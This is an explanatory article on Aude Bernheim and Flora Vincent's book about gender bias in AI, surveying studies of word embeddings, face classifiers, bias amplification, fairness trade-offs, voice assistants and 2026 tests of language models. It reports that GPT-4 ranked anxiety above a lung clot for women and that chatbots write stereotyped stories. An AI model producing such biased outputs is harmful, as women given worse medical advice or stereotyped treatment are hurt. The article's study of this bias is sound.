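# Aude Bernheim and Flora Vincent on gender bias in artificial intelligence

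## Who are Aude Bernheim and Flora Vincent, and what do they argue?

Aude Bernheim and Flora Vincent are French microbiologists who wrote *L'intelligence artificielle, pas sans elles !* ("Artificial intelligence, not without women!"), a book about gender bias in artificial intelligence (AI) that the French publisher Belin released in March 2019. They argue that AI systems pick up sexist patterns from the data they learn from and from the decisions of the people who build them, and that a profession with few women is slow to notice. They also argue that AI can promote equality between women and men. The book predates the chatbots that most people now associate with AI, and its examples come from face recognition, machine translation, job advertisements and software for sorting CVs.

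### The authors and the book

Bernheim and Vincent both study microbes. Bernheim heads a laboratory at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that works on how bacteria defend themselves against viruses and, according to the Vallee Foundation's *Aude Bernheim, PhD*, sits on the French President's scientific advisory board. Vincent received her doctorate from the École normale supérieure in 2016 and has led a group at EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, since September 2022, where she studies how marine microbes interact, according to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *VINCENT Flora*. Their campaigning began in a student science club. According to *Aude Bernheim*, a profile by the French medical research institute Inserm, the two won a European competition for a video on women in science and then founded WAX Science ("What About Xperiencing Science"), an association that fights gender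 stereotypes in science. They founded it in 2013. By the time of the book they also belonged to the orientation committee of the Laboratoire de l'Égalité, an association that works for equality between women and men in employment and has published its own pact on AI. They therefore write as scientists and campaigners. Bernheim has some background in programming, since her team built an algorithm that identifies antiviral systems in bacterial genomes and ran it on more than 21,000 genomes, but fairness in AI is not a research field for either of them, and on biased AI they report other people's findings.

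The book is part of Égale à Égal, a series by the Laboratoire de l'Égalité published by Belin. Inserm says it is meant to warn the general public and decision-makers about the absence of women from the world of algorithms and what may follow if nobody acts. Videos, an exhibition and a comic strip accompany the book, and anyone can reuse them for free with credit. The idea for the book grew out of the authors' association, WAX Science. In *We must educate algorithms* (2020), a UNESCO Courier interview with both authors, Bernheim says they founded the association to examine how a lack of women in research teams might affect the products of research, and that finding gender bias in AI did not really surprise them.

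### Algorithms, training data and bias

An algorithm is a sequence of instructions that a computer follows to solve a problem. The book similarly describes it as a series of elementary instructions and logical operations, in a passage that appears in Université de Bordeaux's exhibition booklet *Des Elles pour le Numérique* (2021). In a traditional program, a person writes every rule, but the systems that concern Bernheim and Vincent mostly work out their rules from examples, called training data. A program for sorting job applications, for instance, might learn from ten years of old applications and a record of who was hired.

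Gender bias here means a systematic difference in how a system represents or treats women and men. Such a difference is not necessarily unfair. For example, doctors would object if medical software did not use separate normal ranges for women's and men's haemoglobin. Bernheim and Vincent usually use "bias" to mean unfair differences, and few readers would dispute that most of their examples are unfair.

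An AI system can reproduce a skew in its data or amplify it. Suppose men make up 60 percent of the people in a collection of office photographs, and a program learns from the collection to label people as men or women. Given new photographs with the same mix, the program reproduces the skew if it labels 60 percent of the people as men, and amplifies it if it labels 75 percent as men. According to Inserm, Bernheim and Vincent warn of both in their book. In their own shorter texts, they more often write that AI "propagates" inequalities, which it can do without amplifying them. A program exactly as skewed as its data can still do a great deal of damage if thousands of employers install it.

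### The argument in six steps

Bernheim and Vincent set out their case most compactly in an article for Hommes & Libertés (2019), the magazine of the French Human Rights League, in the same month as the book. They cover much the same ground in Bernheim and Vincent, in *Artificial intelligence, not without her !*, an undated set of slides on the Council of Europe's website. Their name for the mechanism is "sexist contagion". Vincent told the Courier that a biased algorithm has no single cause. Bias enters at successive stages of construction, and in the great majority of cases nobody intends to discriminate. The authors do not number their claims, but the claims fall into an order:

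1. Few women study computing or work in it.
2. The data are unrepresentative, or they carry stereotypes. Developers calibrate and test a system on examples that may not resemble the people who will use it, as when nine in ten of the faces in a face recognition dataset are men's. Data can also resemble society all too well: translation software that turns "the doctor" into a man and "the nurse" into a woman has learned a common pattern.
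3. Turning a goal into a formula is subjective. A computer needs something it can measure, and even "the best student in the class" allows several measures. The authors call such choices political and social.
4. Evaluation involves trade-offs. No algorithm is perfectly fair, in their view, so somebody has to decide which error rates are acceptable and how to weigh them against speed and against the system's usefulness for other populations. They cite Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who examined 21 definitions of a fair algorithm, each of them part mathematics and part political will.
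5. Reuse spreads errors. Programmers share code and datasets, which makes their work consistent and easy to repeat. It also means that one team's biased dataset or unexamined compromise turns up in the next team's product.
6. Teams with training in spotting stereotypes, their own included, would catch more of these faults, and so would more mixed teams.

The two data problems need different fixes. A developer can correct a shortage of women's faces by collecting more images of women, but training a translation program on more ordinary text will only reinforce its association of nurses with women.

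The shortage of women explains the faults only if mixed teams notice things that all-male teams miss. The claims about data, formulas, evaluation and reuse would hold whoever did the programming, since a team of women who download a skewed dataset would also get skewed results. Bernheim and Vincent see this gap in the argument, and ask on one of their slides whether a sexist field means that "AI IS sexist". In Hommes & Libertés they answer cautiously that it would perhaps have been enough to have on the team Joy Buolamwini or Richard Lee, two people whose faces software had misread. A year and a half later Vincent was blunter, telling the Courier that there will be no willingness to code for equality in teams without women. Training is a separate remedy from recruitment, because men can learn to look for stereotypes and a woman engineer may never have been taught to.

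### How few women?

Bernheim and Vincent's figures describe France at the end of the 2010s. In Hommes & Libertés, they write that women made up 10 percent of students in university computing courses and 11 percent in the computing and communication branches of engineering schools. According to the slides, women hold 12 percent of jobs in the digital sector, excluding marketing and communication, and 56 percent of women in technical jobs leave the field, twice the rate for men. Women also received three of the first 65 Turing prizes, the highest award in computer science. The slides give 11 percent as the share of women engineers who choose computer science, so one of the two descriptions of that figure is probably a mistake.

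These figures vary a lot by source. Pierre-Brossolette, Alberti and colleagues (2023), in *La Femme Invisible dans le numérique*, a report of France's advisory council on gender equality, put women at 23 percent of computing students in 2020–21. The share is unlikely to have jumped from 10 percent in two or three years, so the two figures presumably cover different courses. The report also says that women made up 29 percent of the digital workforce in 2020 but held only 16 percent of its technical jobs, which is the more relevant figure for an argument about who writes the code.

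The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche (2026) reports that women make up around 20 percent of computing students in engineering schools, compared with around 60 percent in chemistry and the life sciences. This does not establish that the share has nearly doubled from the 11 percent given by Bernheim and Vincent, because the ministry's category may be wider than theirs. Men still take about four in five computing places, which is enough for the first step of their argument.

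Bernheim gave the Courier a historical explanation for why so few women work in computing. In the early twentieth century, computing meant tedious calculation with little prestige, and women did much of it. In 1984 they still made up 37 percent of employees in the American computer industry. Then the personal computer arrived, the industry grew rich, the male "geek" became its public face, and women moved to the margins. She concludes that boys' affinity for computers is cultural. She compares American employees in 1984 with French students in 2018, so her figures cannot measure the decline, but they are evidence against the idea that women have a fixed distaste for the subject. In the slides, Bernheim and Vincent add pressures on individuals, including sexist behaviour during studies, feeling like an impostor, and letters of recommendation that describe women and men in different words.

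Bernheim and Vincent discuss this shortage at length. In *Artificial intelligence, not without her!*, a 52-minute recorded talk for PSL University in Paris, Bernheim spends about fifteen minutes on women's place in AI, eight on how AI reproduces inequalities, twelve on unconscious bias and seven on how AI can promote equality.

### Inclusive thinking

Bernheim and Vincent see the shortage of women as a symptom of a wider lack of "inclusive thinking" (*pensée inclusive*). By this they mean the habit of checking that a product or piece of research meant for as many people as possible does not leave out part of the population. An engineer who tests a face recognition program only on himself and his colleagues, finds that it works and ships it has skipped this check, even if he has no ill will towards anyone.

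The idea owes much to Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford, and to the Gendered Innovations approach, which brings feminist questions into engineering, mathematics and biology. In Hommes & Libertés, Bernheim and Vincent reduce it to two questions for developers: does my final product reach both men and women, and if so, does it affect them differently? Most of their examples come from outside AI. Researchers should test a drug's side effects on female mice as well as male ones. A city that separates its travel data by sex may end up with different bus routes. Crash-test dummies modelled on a 70-kilogram man don't reliably show how a seat belt will hold a pregnant woman.

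In each case, splitting the data by sex revealed the difference, or would have if someone had done it. This is the most practical part of Bernheim and Vincent's case, because anyone can do it. They write that scientists must consider sex and gender in the research itself, as well as how many women science employs, and they complain that few scientists have any training in this. Vincent credits Schiebinger with showing that research teams with more women are more likely to consider gender in their studies. This could be because women raise the question, or because teams already interested in gender attract more women.

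### AI as a lever for equality

Some of Bernheim and Vincent's proposals aim to repair AI, and they do not want less of it. In the Courier, Bernheim calls for databases that represent the full diversity of the population, and Vincent calls for independent evaluation and transparency. Vincent also recommends the Hippocratic Oath for Data Scientists, a charter by the French collective Data for Good that lists things to check before putting an algorithm to use.

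Other proposals turn AI on inequality outside the computer. One use is diagnosis. In 2016 Google produced a program that measured how long women speak in major American films and showed how little that is, a count that would take human viewers a very long time. Another use is to create what is missing. Here Bernheim and Vincent point to an article in the magazine *Wired* on using AI to fix Wikipedia's gender problem, and to Jess Wade, a British physicist known for writing Wikipedia biographies of women scientists. Under the heading "Encoding equality !" they then list four things that software could do:

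- recommend as many women as men for a given job
- ensure equal salaries
- diagnose gender inequality within a workplace in fine detail and suggest solutions to fit
- rewrite a whole text in gender-neutral form

These ideas appear on a slide, with no designs or trials behind them, and the first is less simple than it looks. Suppose that ten women and ninety men apply for a job and the software recommends ten people. If it must recommend equal numbers of women and men, it picks five of each, and each woman's chance of selection is nine times a man's. If it must give women and men equal chances, it picks one woman and nine men. Both rules are fairness criteria, mathematical conditions that a system must meet to count as fair, and here no system can meet both. Bernheim and Vincent make the same point about evaluation in general, but on the slide they choose equal numbers without arguing for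 it.

### Uses of the book

The book has also been used as teaching material. In 2021 Bordeaux Métropole and the Université de Bordeaux commissioned an exhibition on women in computing from Croc en Jambe, a local collective of comics artists, and the booklet cites the book as its inspiration. Baudon (2022) presented the exhibition to French computer scientists in the bulletin of their learned society. The booklet follows Bernheim and Vincent on most points and keeps the word "perhaps" in their claim about mixed teams. It differs from them on one point, describing algorithms as reproducing inequalities without being able to correct them, which rules out using AI to promote equality.

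*L'intelligence artificielle, avec elles !*, a careers sheet from Onisep, the French public agency that informs pupils about courses and jobs, goes further in using the argument to encourage women to work in AI. It presents hiring many more women as one remedy for sexist AI and describes the field as a promising one for them. The sheet lists the book as its only source, but its passage on voice assistants relies on a UNESCO report from May 2019, two months after the book came out. The sheet is therefore not a reliable guide to what Bernheim and Vincent wrote.

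## Does biased training data make language and image systems sexist?

Bernheim and Vincent's claim about data is fairly easy to test, because researchers can measure which patterns a program learned from text or photographs. The best-known tests on text date from 2016 and 2017, before the book, and support the basic claim that software trained on ordinary writing also learns common stereotypes. It is harder to show whether those stereotypes then lead to worse treatment of women.

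### How words become numbers

A computer cannot calculate with the word "nurse", so programmers replace it with a word embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the word. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used embeddings from a method called GloVe. For each word in a huge collection of web text, the program counts the other words that appear within a ten-word window. "Nurse" often appears near "hospital" and "patient", and so does "doctor", while "carburettor" rarely does. Without using any definitions, the program then compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word, so that words with similar neighbours get similar lists.

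Each list works like an arrow. The program compares two words by taking the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The arrows also allow a kind of arithmetic. Imagine an embedding with only two numbers per word, one for royalty and one for maleness. "Man" is (0, 1), "woman" is (0, −1) and "king" is (1, 1). To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", the program starts from "king", subtracts "man" and adds "woman":

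(1, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, −1)

The result is royal and female, so the answer is "queen". A real embedding has no labelled columns and the sum never exactly matches a word, so the program returns the closest word.

### Programmers and homemakers

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied this arithmetic to a public embedding of Google News articles. Besides the analogy in their title, the embedding produced "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". They then used a program to generate 150 word pairs that differed in the same way as "she" and "he", and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each pair. At least half the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the pairs, such as nurse and surgeon. They rated 72 as appropriate, such as queen and king.

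The team also ranked occupations by how much closer they lay to "she" or to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protege at the male end. The ranking correlated moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' views of which jobs are stereotypically female or male.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (the last of whom Bernheim and Vincent cite on definitions of fairness) borrowed a test from psychology. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair two ideas, on the theory that they pair associated ideas faster. Words have no reaction times, so the researchers used cosines instead. For each first name, they computed

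association = average cosine with career words − average cosine with family words

and compared eight male names with eight female ones. The men's names lay closer to career words, by 1.81 standard deviations. Psychologists call 0.8 a large effect in people, though Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers directly, because the "subjects" here are words. Female terms also lay closer to the arts than to mathematics or science.

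Their other main result was a correlation of 0.90, across 50 occupations, between how strongly the embedding associated a job's name with women and the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. A good deal of what the embedding had absorbed was therefore true. This becomes a problem when software applies a fact about a group to one of its members. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a computer science student at a university whose student pages are identical except for the names. Because the embedding puts computing terms closer to male names, it could cause John's page to rank above Mary's.

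### A rigged analogy and a superficial repair

The famous homemaker analogy is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out that the standard code never returns a word from the question, so it cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to …" with "doctor", the fair answer. When the researchers removed this restriction, the ordinary method returned "doctor", and for the programmer question it returned "computer programmer".

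With the same change, "man is to king as woman is to …" returns "king" instead of "queen". Accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74 to 21 percent. "Man" and "woman" have similar neighbours in text, so swapping one for the other barely changes the sum, and the closest word is often the one the program started from. The rule forces the program to return a different word.

Small choices, such as vocabulary size, also affect the results. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept only the 50,000 most frequent words when they generated their pairs. Nissim and colleagues applied the same formula to "doctor" and got "midwife" with that cutoff, "nurse" with a smaller vocabulary and "gynecologist" with a larger one. Researchers can also find what they expect. One team studying racial bias accidentally ran its query backwards and still got an analogy that seemed to support its thesis.

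There is still other evidence that embeddings are biased. The ranking of occupations and the comparison of names involve no analogies, so the forbidden-word rule cannot have produced those results. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases and object only to using analogies as proof.

The other correction is that the proposed fix leaves much of the bias in place. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed finding the direction in the embedding that runs from "he" to "she" and removing it from every word that ought to be neutral. Afterwards, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". But Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched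 the words' original gender leaning with 99.9 percent accuracy before the fix and 92.5 percent after it.

Some of that clustering is harmless. The most female words on their list include "bra" and "breastfeeding", which are related regardless of anyone's views about women. The same can't be said of "receptionist" and "hairdresser". Deleting explicit mentions of gender does not stop software from inferring it from other words, which matters for any program that reads CVs.

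### Doctors and nurses in translation

Bernheim and Vincent's example of stereotyped translation arises because English does not mark the sex of "the nurse", but French needs either *infirmier* or *infirmière*. If a program must produce one answer, its best guess is the form more common in its training text. Caliskan and colleagues reported that popular online translators carried some of the biases they had measured, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives Google Translate as an example. These works describe the services of their time, which may have changed since. One remedy is to show both forms or ask the user which one is right.

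### Faces

Critics of photo datasets usually object to who is missing from them. In Hommes & Libertés, Bernheim and Vincent write that Joy Buolamwini, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried a face recognition program in 2016 and found that it struggled with her face. She investigated and found that the software worked better on white men than on dark-skinned women.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) formally tested commercial software that labels faces as female or male, a narrower task than recognising people. Existing collections of test photographs had few dark-skinned women, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high shares of women in parliament and their range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type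 on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

All three products Buolamwini and Gebru tested did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7 percent, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The products made these errors even though the portraits were easy material, with steady lighting and people facing the camera. Buolamwini and Gebru also cite a 2015 report by the American standards agency NIST, in which gender classifiers performed worse on women's faces than on men's.

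Bernheim and Vincent's summary is therefore right about who lost out. Their example of a 90 percent male dataset is more extreme than the collections that Buolamwini and Gebru describe, and it leaves out half the problem:

| Collection of faces | Men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), celebrity photographs | about 78% | no figure given |
| IJB-A, a US government benchmark | about 75% | 4.4% |
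| Adience, a gender and age benchmark | 48% | 7.4% |
| The new parliamentary collection | 55% | 21.3% |

Adience has slightly more women than men but very few darker-skinned women. A developer who checked only the balance of the sexes would have approved it for testing.

These collections are for testing software, and the study does not show what the three companies trained their products on. Skewed training data are a likely cause of the errors, but there are others. For example, Buolamwini and Gebru mention that default camera settings suit lighter skin, which can leave darker faces badly exposed before any software processes them. The error rates also come from three products from before 2018. Vendors can retrain such software, so 34.7 percent can't be taken as the error rate of face analysis in 2026.

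### When a program exaggerates its data

A program can amplify the skew in its data because developers usually reward it for being right as often as possible.

Suppose that two thirds of the people in a set of cooking photographs are women, and that 90 of the photographs are too blurred to show whether the cook is a woman or a man. If the program randomly labels 60 of these cooks as women and 30 as men, it will get about 50 right. If it labels all 90 as women, it will get about 60 right. A program trained only for accuracy will therefore learn to label a cook as a woman whenever it is unsure, and will mislabel all the men in the blurred photographs.

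Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found this pattern in a real system. They trained a program on photographs that people had labelled with the activity and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33 percent of the cooking photographs, but when the program labelled new photographs, it named a man as the cook in only 16 percent. The blurred-photograph story produces an effect of about the same size. If the program labels the clear half of the cooking photographs correctly and calls every cook in the blurred half a woman, men will make up 16.5 percent of the cooks. This is only an illustration, because the real program weighed many clues at once.

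The shift was larger for other activities. Men were 40 percent of the people shown serving in the training photographs, but only 12 percent in the program's output. The program also exaggerated male majorities, with the people "tuning" something going from 88 percent male to entirely male.

Cooking was not typical, however. Of the 212 activities examined, about 46 percent showed any amplification, and the average increase was five percentage points. Activities that were already very skewed gained seven points on average. In a separate test, the program had to label everyday objects in a photograph and the sex of the person with them. Amplification affected about two thirds of the objects, with a smaller average increase of under four points. Some AI systems therefore amplify bias in some of their outputs, and anyone who wants to know whether a particular system does so has to measure it.

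Amplification should be worst when the data are lopsided and the program's predictions are often uncertain. Predictions in the activity test were often uncertain, judging by the program's score of about 24 percent on the standard accuracy measure for its task. A program that could better identify the cook from the image would rely less on how often men and women cook in the training data. This is an inference from how such programs learn, and Zhao and colleagues left open whether other kinds of model amplify bias more or less than theirs.

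They showed that amplification can be partly avoided by adjusting the program's output so that the share of men in each activity stays close to the share in the training data. On new test photographs, this reduced the average amplification in activities by about 40 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the share of men rose from 16 to 20 percent. Even a perfect adjustment would raise it only to 33 percent, the share in the training data. Someone who thinks the training data are themselves unfair would have to specify a different target.

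### Feedback

Amplification happens within a single round of training, while feedback takes at least two because one system's output has to end up in the next system's training data. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists feedback among four ways AI harms women.

Exaggeration and feedback can combine. If a developer trained a new program on the labels from the cooking example, it would start with men at 16 percent, and if it exaggerated as much as the old one, it would end at around 8. But a program that reproduced its data without exaggerating would keep the share at 16 percent however often developers repeated the process, and adding new photographs labelled by people would raise it. Feedback therefore depends on how much machine output gets into the next dataset and whether anyone corrects it first. The institute's summary gives no figures for either, so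 feedback is a plausible risk of unknown size.

### Large language models in 2026

Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from far more text than the early embeddings did. Developers also train them further to avoid offensive answers, and on some tests this appears to have worked. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7 percent on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people.

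In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write short stories in ten languages rather than asking them about stereotypes directly. Each request specified one trait of the main character, such as being a woman or working in administration, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model had to invent the rest. This produced about 650,000 stories. The researchers used other language models to extract the characters' traits, then looked for combinations of traits that came up at least twice as often as expected.

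A panel of 247 people in Britain then rated how harmful each association was. By their ratings, every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations and about 200 harmless ones. Larger and more capable models did no better than the others. Telling a model to avoid stereotypes tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

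The results for women are more mixed than the headline figures. When the request specified a woman, only three of the 23 models gave her an administrative job often enough to count in the results for all languages combined. When the request specified an administrative job, the link with women appeared in all ten languages. A model that does not tend to give women office jobs can therefore still tend to portray office workers as women. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries.

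Most of the harmful associations appeared in fewer languages than the one about office workers. For a given model, about half appeared in only one or two of the ten languages, so a company that tests its chatbot only in English will miss many of them. The panel was British and 90 percent white, so it may also have missed insults that would be obvious to a reader in Cairo or Kyiv.

Many associations appeared in models from several companies. Le Jeune and colleagues take this as a sign that the associations came from similar training text and correction methods. That is a reasonable guess, but the study did not vary the training data, so it cannot prove this. Several of the researchers work for Giskard, which LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) describes as a specialist in AI security. The company has a commercial interest in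 finding faults in models, though it has published its data and code for others to check.

### From association to treatment

Caliskan and colleagues call biased associations "stereotyped" and reserve "prejudiced" for actions based on them. By this distinction, a model that makes its fictional secretaries women is stereotyped, but it has not yet affected a real secretary. As evidence that the two are linked, they cite an earlier experiment in which American employers offered more interviews to applicants with typically white names than to applicants with identical CVs and typically Black names. The embedding placed those same white names closer to pleasant words. The match is suggestive, but it concerns race, not gender, and human employers made the decisions.

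A language model can treat women and men unequally. According to the Gender Equity Policy Institute, when GPT-4 ranked possible diagnoses for a patient whose breathlessness came from a blood clot in the lung, it ranked panic or anxiety higher if the patient was a woman. A doctor who followed that ranking might miss a life-threatening condition. This example does not show that the models with the most stereotyped stories also give women the worst advice, and StereoTales did not test that. Stereotyped associations are a reason to check whether a system treats women worse, which requires an audit study that gives it the same case twice with only the person's sex changed.

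## Do designers' choices and the makeup of their teams cause the bias?

Two programs trained on the same data can differ in how they treat women, because each design team decides what its program should optimize and which mistakes are acceptable. On their slides, Bernheim and Vincent compare writing code to writing a text, which always carries its author's style and subjectivity. It is fairly easy to show that designers' choices matter, but much harder to show that mixed teams make better ones. A large experiment on programmers only partly supports that idea.

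### Who is the best student?

Suppose a school wants a program to pick the best student in a class. In Hommes & Libertés, Bernheim and Vincent list three things "best" could mean: the highest mark in the final exam, the highest average over the year, or the most progress. With these invented marks out of 20, each definition produces a different winner:

| Student | First exam | Final exam | Average over the year | Progress |
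|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 14 | **18** | 14 | +4 |
| Camille | 15 | 15 | **16** | 0 |
| Nadia | 6 | 14 | 11 | **+8** |

The school could combine the measures, but then somebody has to decide how much each one counts. If the final exam and the yearly average count equally, Hugo beats Camille by 16 to 15.5. If the average counts for 80 percent, Camille beats Hugo by 15.8 to 14.8.

The choice between these definitions affects equality when a measure suits one sex's circumstances better than the other's. For example, a company that scores dedication by hours in the office after six will mark down employees who have to collect a child from nursery, who are more often women. None of these definitions is a programming error, and collecting more marks would not settle which one to use.

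### Why no algorithm is perfectly fair

After choosing a goal, developers have to decide what counts as a fair result. Some of the 21 definitions of fairness that Bernheim and Vincent cite conflict, so no algorithm can meet them all.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a training course, and the records mark 50 of the men and 30 of the women as suitable. A program that predicts the records perfectly has an error rate of zero for both sexes, but it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. If the developers want equal selection rates and still have 80 places, the program must select 40 of each, which means rejecting at least 10 suitable men and accepting at least 10 unsuitable women.

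If the records show different shares of suitable men and women, a program that selects better than chance cannot have both equal selection rates and equal error rates. Choosing names at random would equalize both, but it would ignore suitability.

The records may also be wrong. Suppose that 40 of the women are suitable but past assessors overlooked 10 of them. A program that matches the records will reject those 10, and its measured error rate will still be zero, because the developers measure errors against the same records. Developers therefore cannot detect bias already in the records by checking that error rates are equal. Selecting 40 women would match the number who are suitable, although the program would have little to help it find the 10 who were overlooked.

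Real programs make mistakes, which creates another conflict. If two groups differ in their share of suitable people, an imperfect program cannot make equally reliable selections from both groups and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version of this result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), as did Alexandra Chouldechova in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017).

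The training course shows why. Let the program find 80 percent of the suitable people of each sex, and let 80 percent of the people it selects be suitable:

- Among the men, it selects 50, of whom 40 are suitable and 10 are not.
- Among the women, it selects 30, of whom 24 are suitable and 6 are not.

Although the program looks even-handed so far, it is more than twice as likely to accept an unsuitable man as an unsuitable woman. It accepted 10 of the 50 unsuitable men, or 20 percent, and 6 of the 70 unsuitable women, or about 9 percent. A more accurate program would narrow this gap but not close it.

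The slides refer to the best-known dispute of this kind, which concerns COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as higher-risk about twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. Because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, no program could have met both standards unless its predictions were perfect.

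Bernheim and Vincent are therefore right that somebody has to make a political choice. But the theorems apply to any team, whatever its gender makeup. A mixed team might choose a different fairness criterion, but it would still have to give something up.

### Voice assistants

Amazon chose a woman's name and voice for Alexa. Because these did not come from training data, voice assistants are a clearer case of designers' responsibility than translation or face analysis.

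UNESCO criticised such choices in *I'd Blush If I Could*, a study published in May 2019. The title was Siri's reply when a user called it a bitch. Gülser Corat, UNESCO's director for gender equality at the time, discusses the study in *Can artificial intelligence be unbiased?* (2024), an interview published by CAIM, a University of Bern research centre. She says over 90 percent of voice assistants in 2019 had female voices, names and personas. She argues that an obliging female helper who responds to blunt commands signals that women are docile and eager to please. Her recommendations include an end to female defaults, a neutral "machine gender", and assistants that discourage sexist insults.

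Companies have since done some of this. Apple had already replaced Siri's reply with a flat statement that it did not know how to respond. In 2021, Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female voice by default and asked them to choose a voice, and Amazon added a male-sounding option to Alexa.

The UNESCO study attributed the flirtatious replies to overwhelmingly male engineering teams. That may be right, but companies said they used women's voices because customers preferred them. A mixed team that followed the same customer research might well have made the same choice. The 90 percent figure counts designs, so it does not measure how those designs affect the way people treat women.

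### How people treat a female assistant

A 2026 experiment suggests that users treat an AI assistant differently depending on its apparent sex. Researchers had 189 people do office tasks in virtual reality and gave them real money to share with their AI assistants. The assistants were a text chatbot, a desk robot and a human-like figure called either Johan or Johanna (Tilo, 2026, *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds*). All used the same language model. People paid both human-like figures more than the robot, but they paid Johanna less than Johan. Both women and men did this, although participants said in interviews that they had no preference between male and female attributes.

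Tilo and other journalists report that Johanna received 10.25 percent less than Johan, but they probably misread the figure. In *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins*, Loupia (2026) reports that 93 people worked with Johan and 96 with Johanna. They had four Swiss francs to share, and Johanna received 42 centimes less on average. If 42 centimes were 10.25 percent of Johan's pay, Johan would have received about 4.10 francs, more than the whole pot. The gap is more likely about a tenth of the pot, which would make it a larger share of Johan's pay. For instance, if Johan received two francs, Johanna received 21 percent less.

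It is less clear why people paid Johanna less. The researchers, as Tilo quotes them, found no significant difference in trust or in the credit people gave the two assistants, although the summary in Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) suggests that people trust male agents more. The researchers did find that people considered Johanna less human-like, and Landymore (2026), in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*, reports that people generally gave human-like assistants more money. So people may have paid Johanna less because they undervalue women's work, or because they found this particular character less human-like than Johan. With only one character of each sex, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

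An experiment based on labels has less of this problem. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and as male, female or another gender. In this game, both players do well if they cooperate, but a player who betrays a cooperative partner does even better, at the partner's expense. According to *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, an announcement by LMU Munich, people exploited AI partners labelled female at least as much as they exploited human women. They tended to distrust AI partners labelled male, much as they distrusted human men.

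People also respond to the gender of an AI manager. In the trials reported in *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers*, teams of three worked under a human or AI manager who gave one of them an award. Participants had no strong preference at the start, but after the award, the winners responded more positively to male managers, whether human or AI.

These results suggest that part of the bias comes from users. They underpaid Johanna without being programmed to, although a designer had chosen to give them a female character. A company that expects such reactions could use a neutral character, let users choose, or avoid making assistants look human. The experiments do not show which option is best. Nor do they test Corat's larger worry, that giving orders to a female assistant changes how people treat real women. To test that, researchers would have to measure people's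 behaviour towards women before and after they used such an assistant.

### Do women write less biased code?

Bernheim and Vincent quote Joy Buolamwini on one of their slides as saying that whoever codes a system builds their own view of the world into it. Having more women programmers could make programs less sexist for three reasons, each of which needs its own evidence: women might write less biased code, mixed teams might make fewer shared mistakes, or people whom a system fails might notice the failure sooner.

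Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested whether women write less biased code. They asked about 400 machine learning programmers each to write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. The programmers then applied their programs to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions. Most of the programmers did the task as graded homework for a course at a large research university, and 60 were freelancers. Women made up 29 percent of the group.

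The training data came from an international survey of adult skills. The researchers randomly assigned each programmer to one of four groups:

- The control group received flawed training data.
- Another group received representative data.
- A third group received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last group received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting the flaw.

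The conference summary of *Biased Programmers?* (2020) describes the flawed data as a convenience sample of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. The researchers checked the predictions against real scores and ran an audit study on gender.

Most of the bias came from the data. Programmers who received representative data wrote less biased programs, and about a third of the benefit arose because they worked harder and responded more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, ethnic minorities, or people who scored low on an implicit association test about gender and careers wrote less biased programs than other programmers. VentureBeat first reported the study under a headline that called white men the worst at reducing AI bias, and then corrected it.

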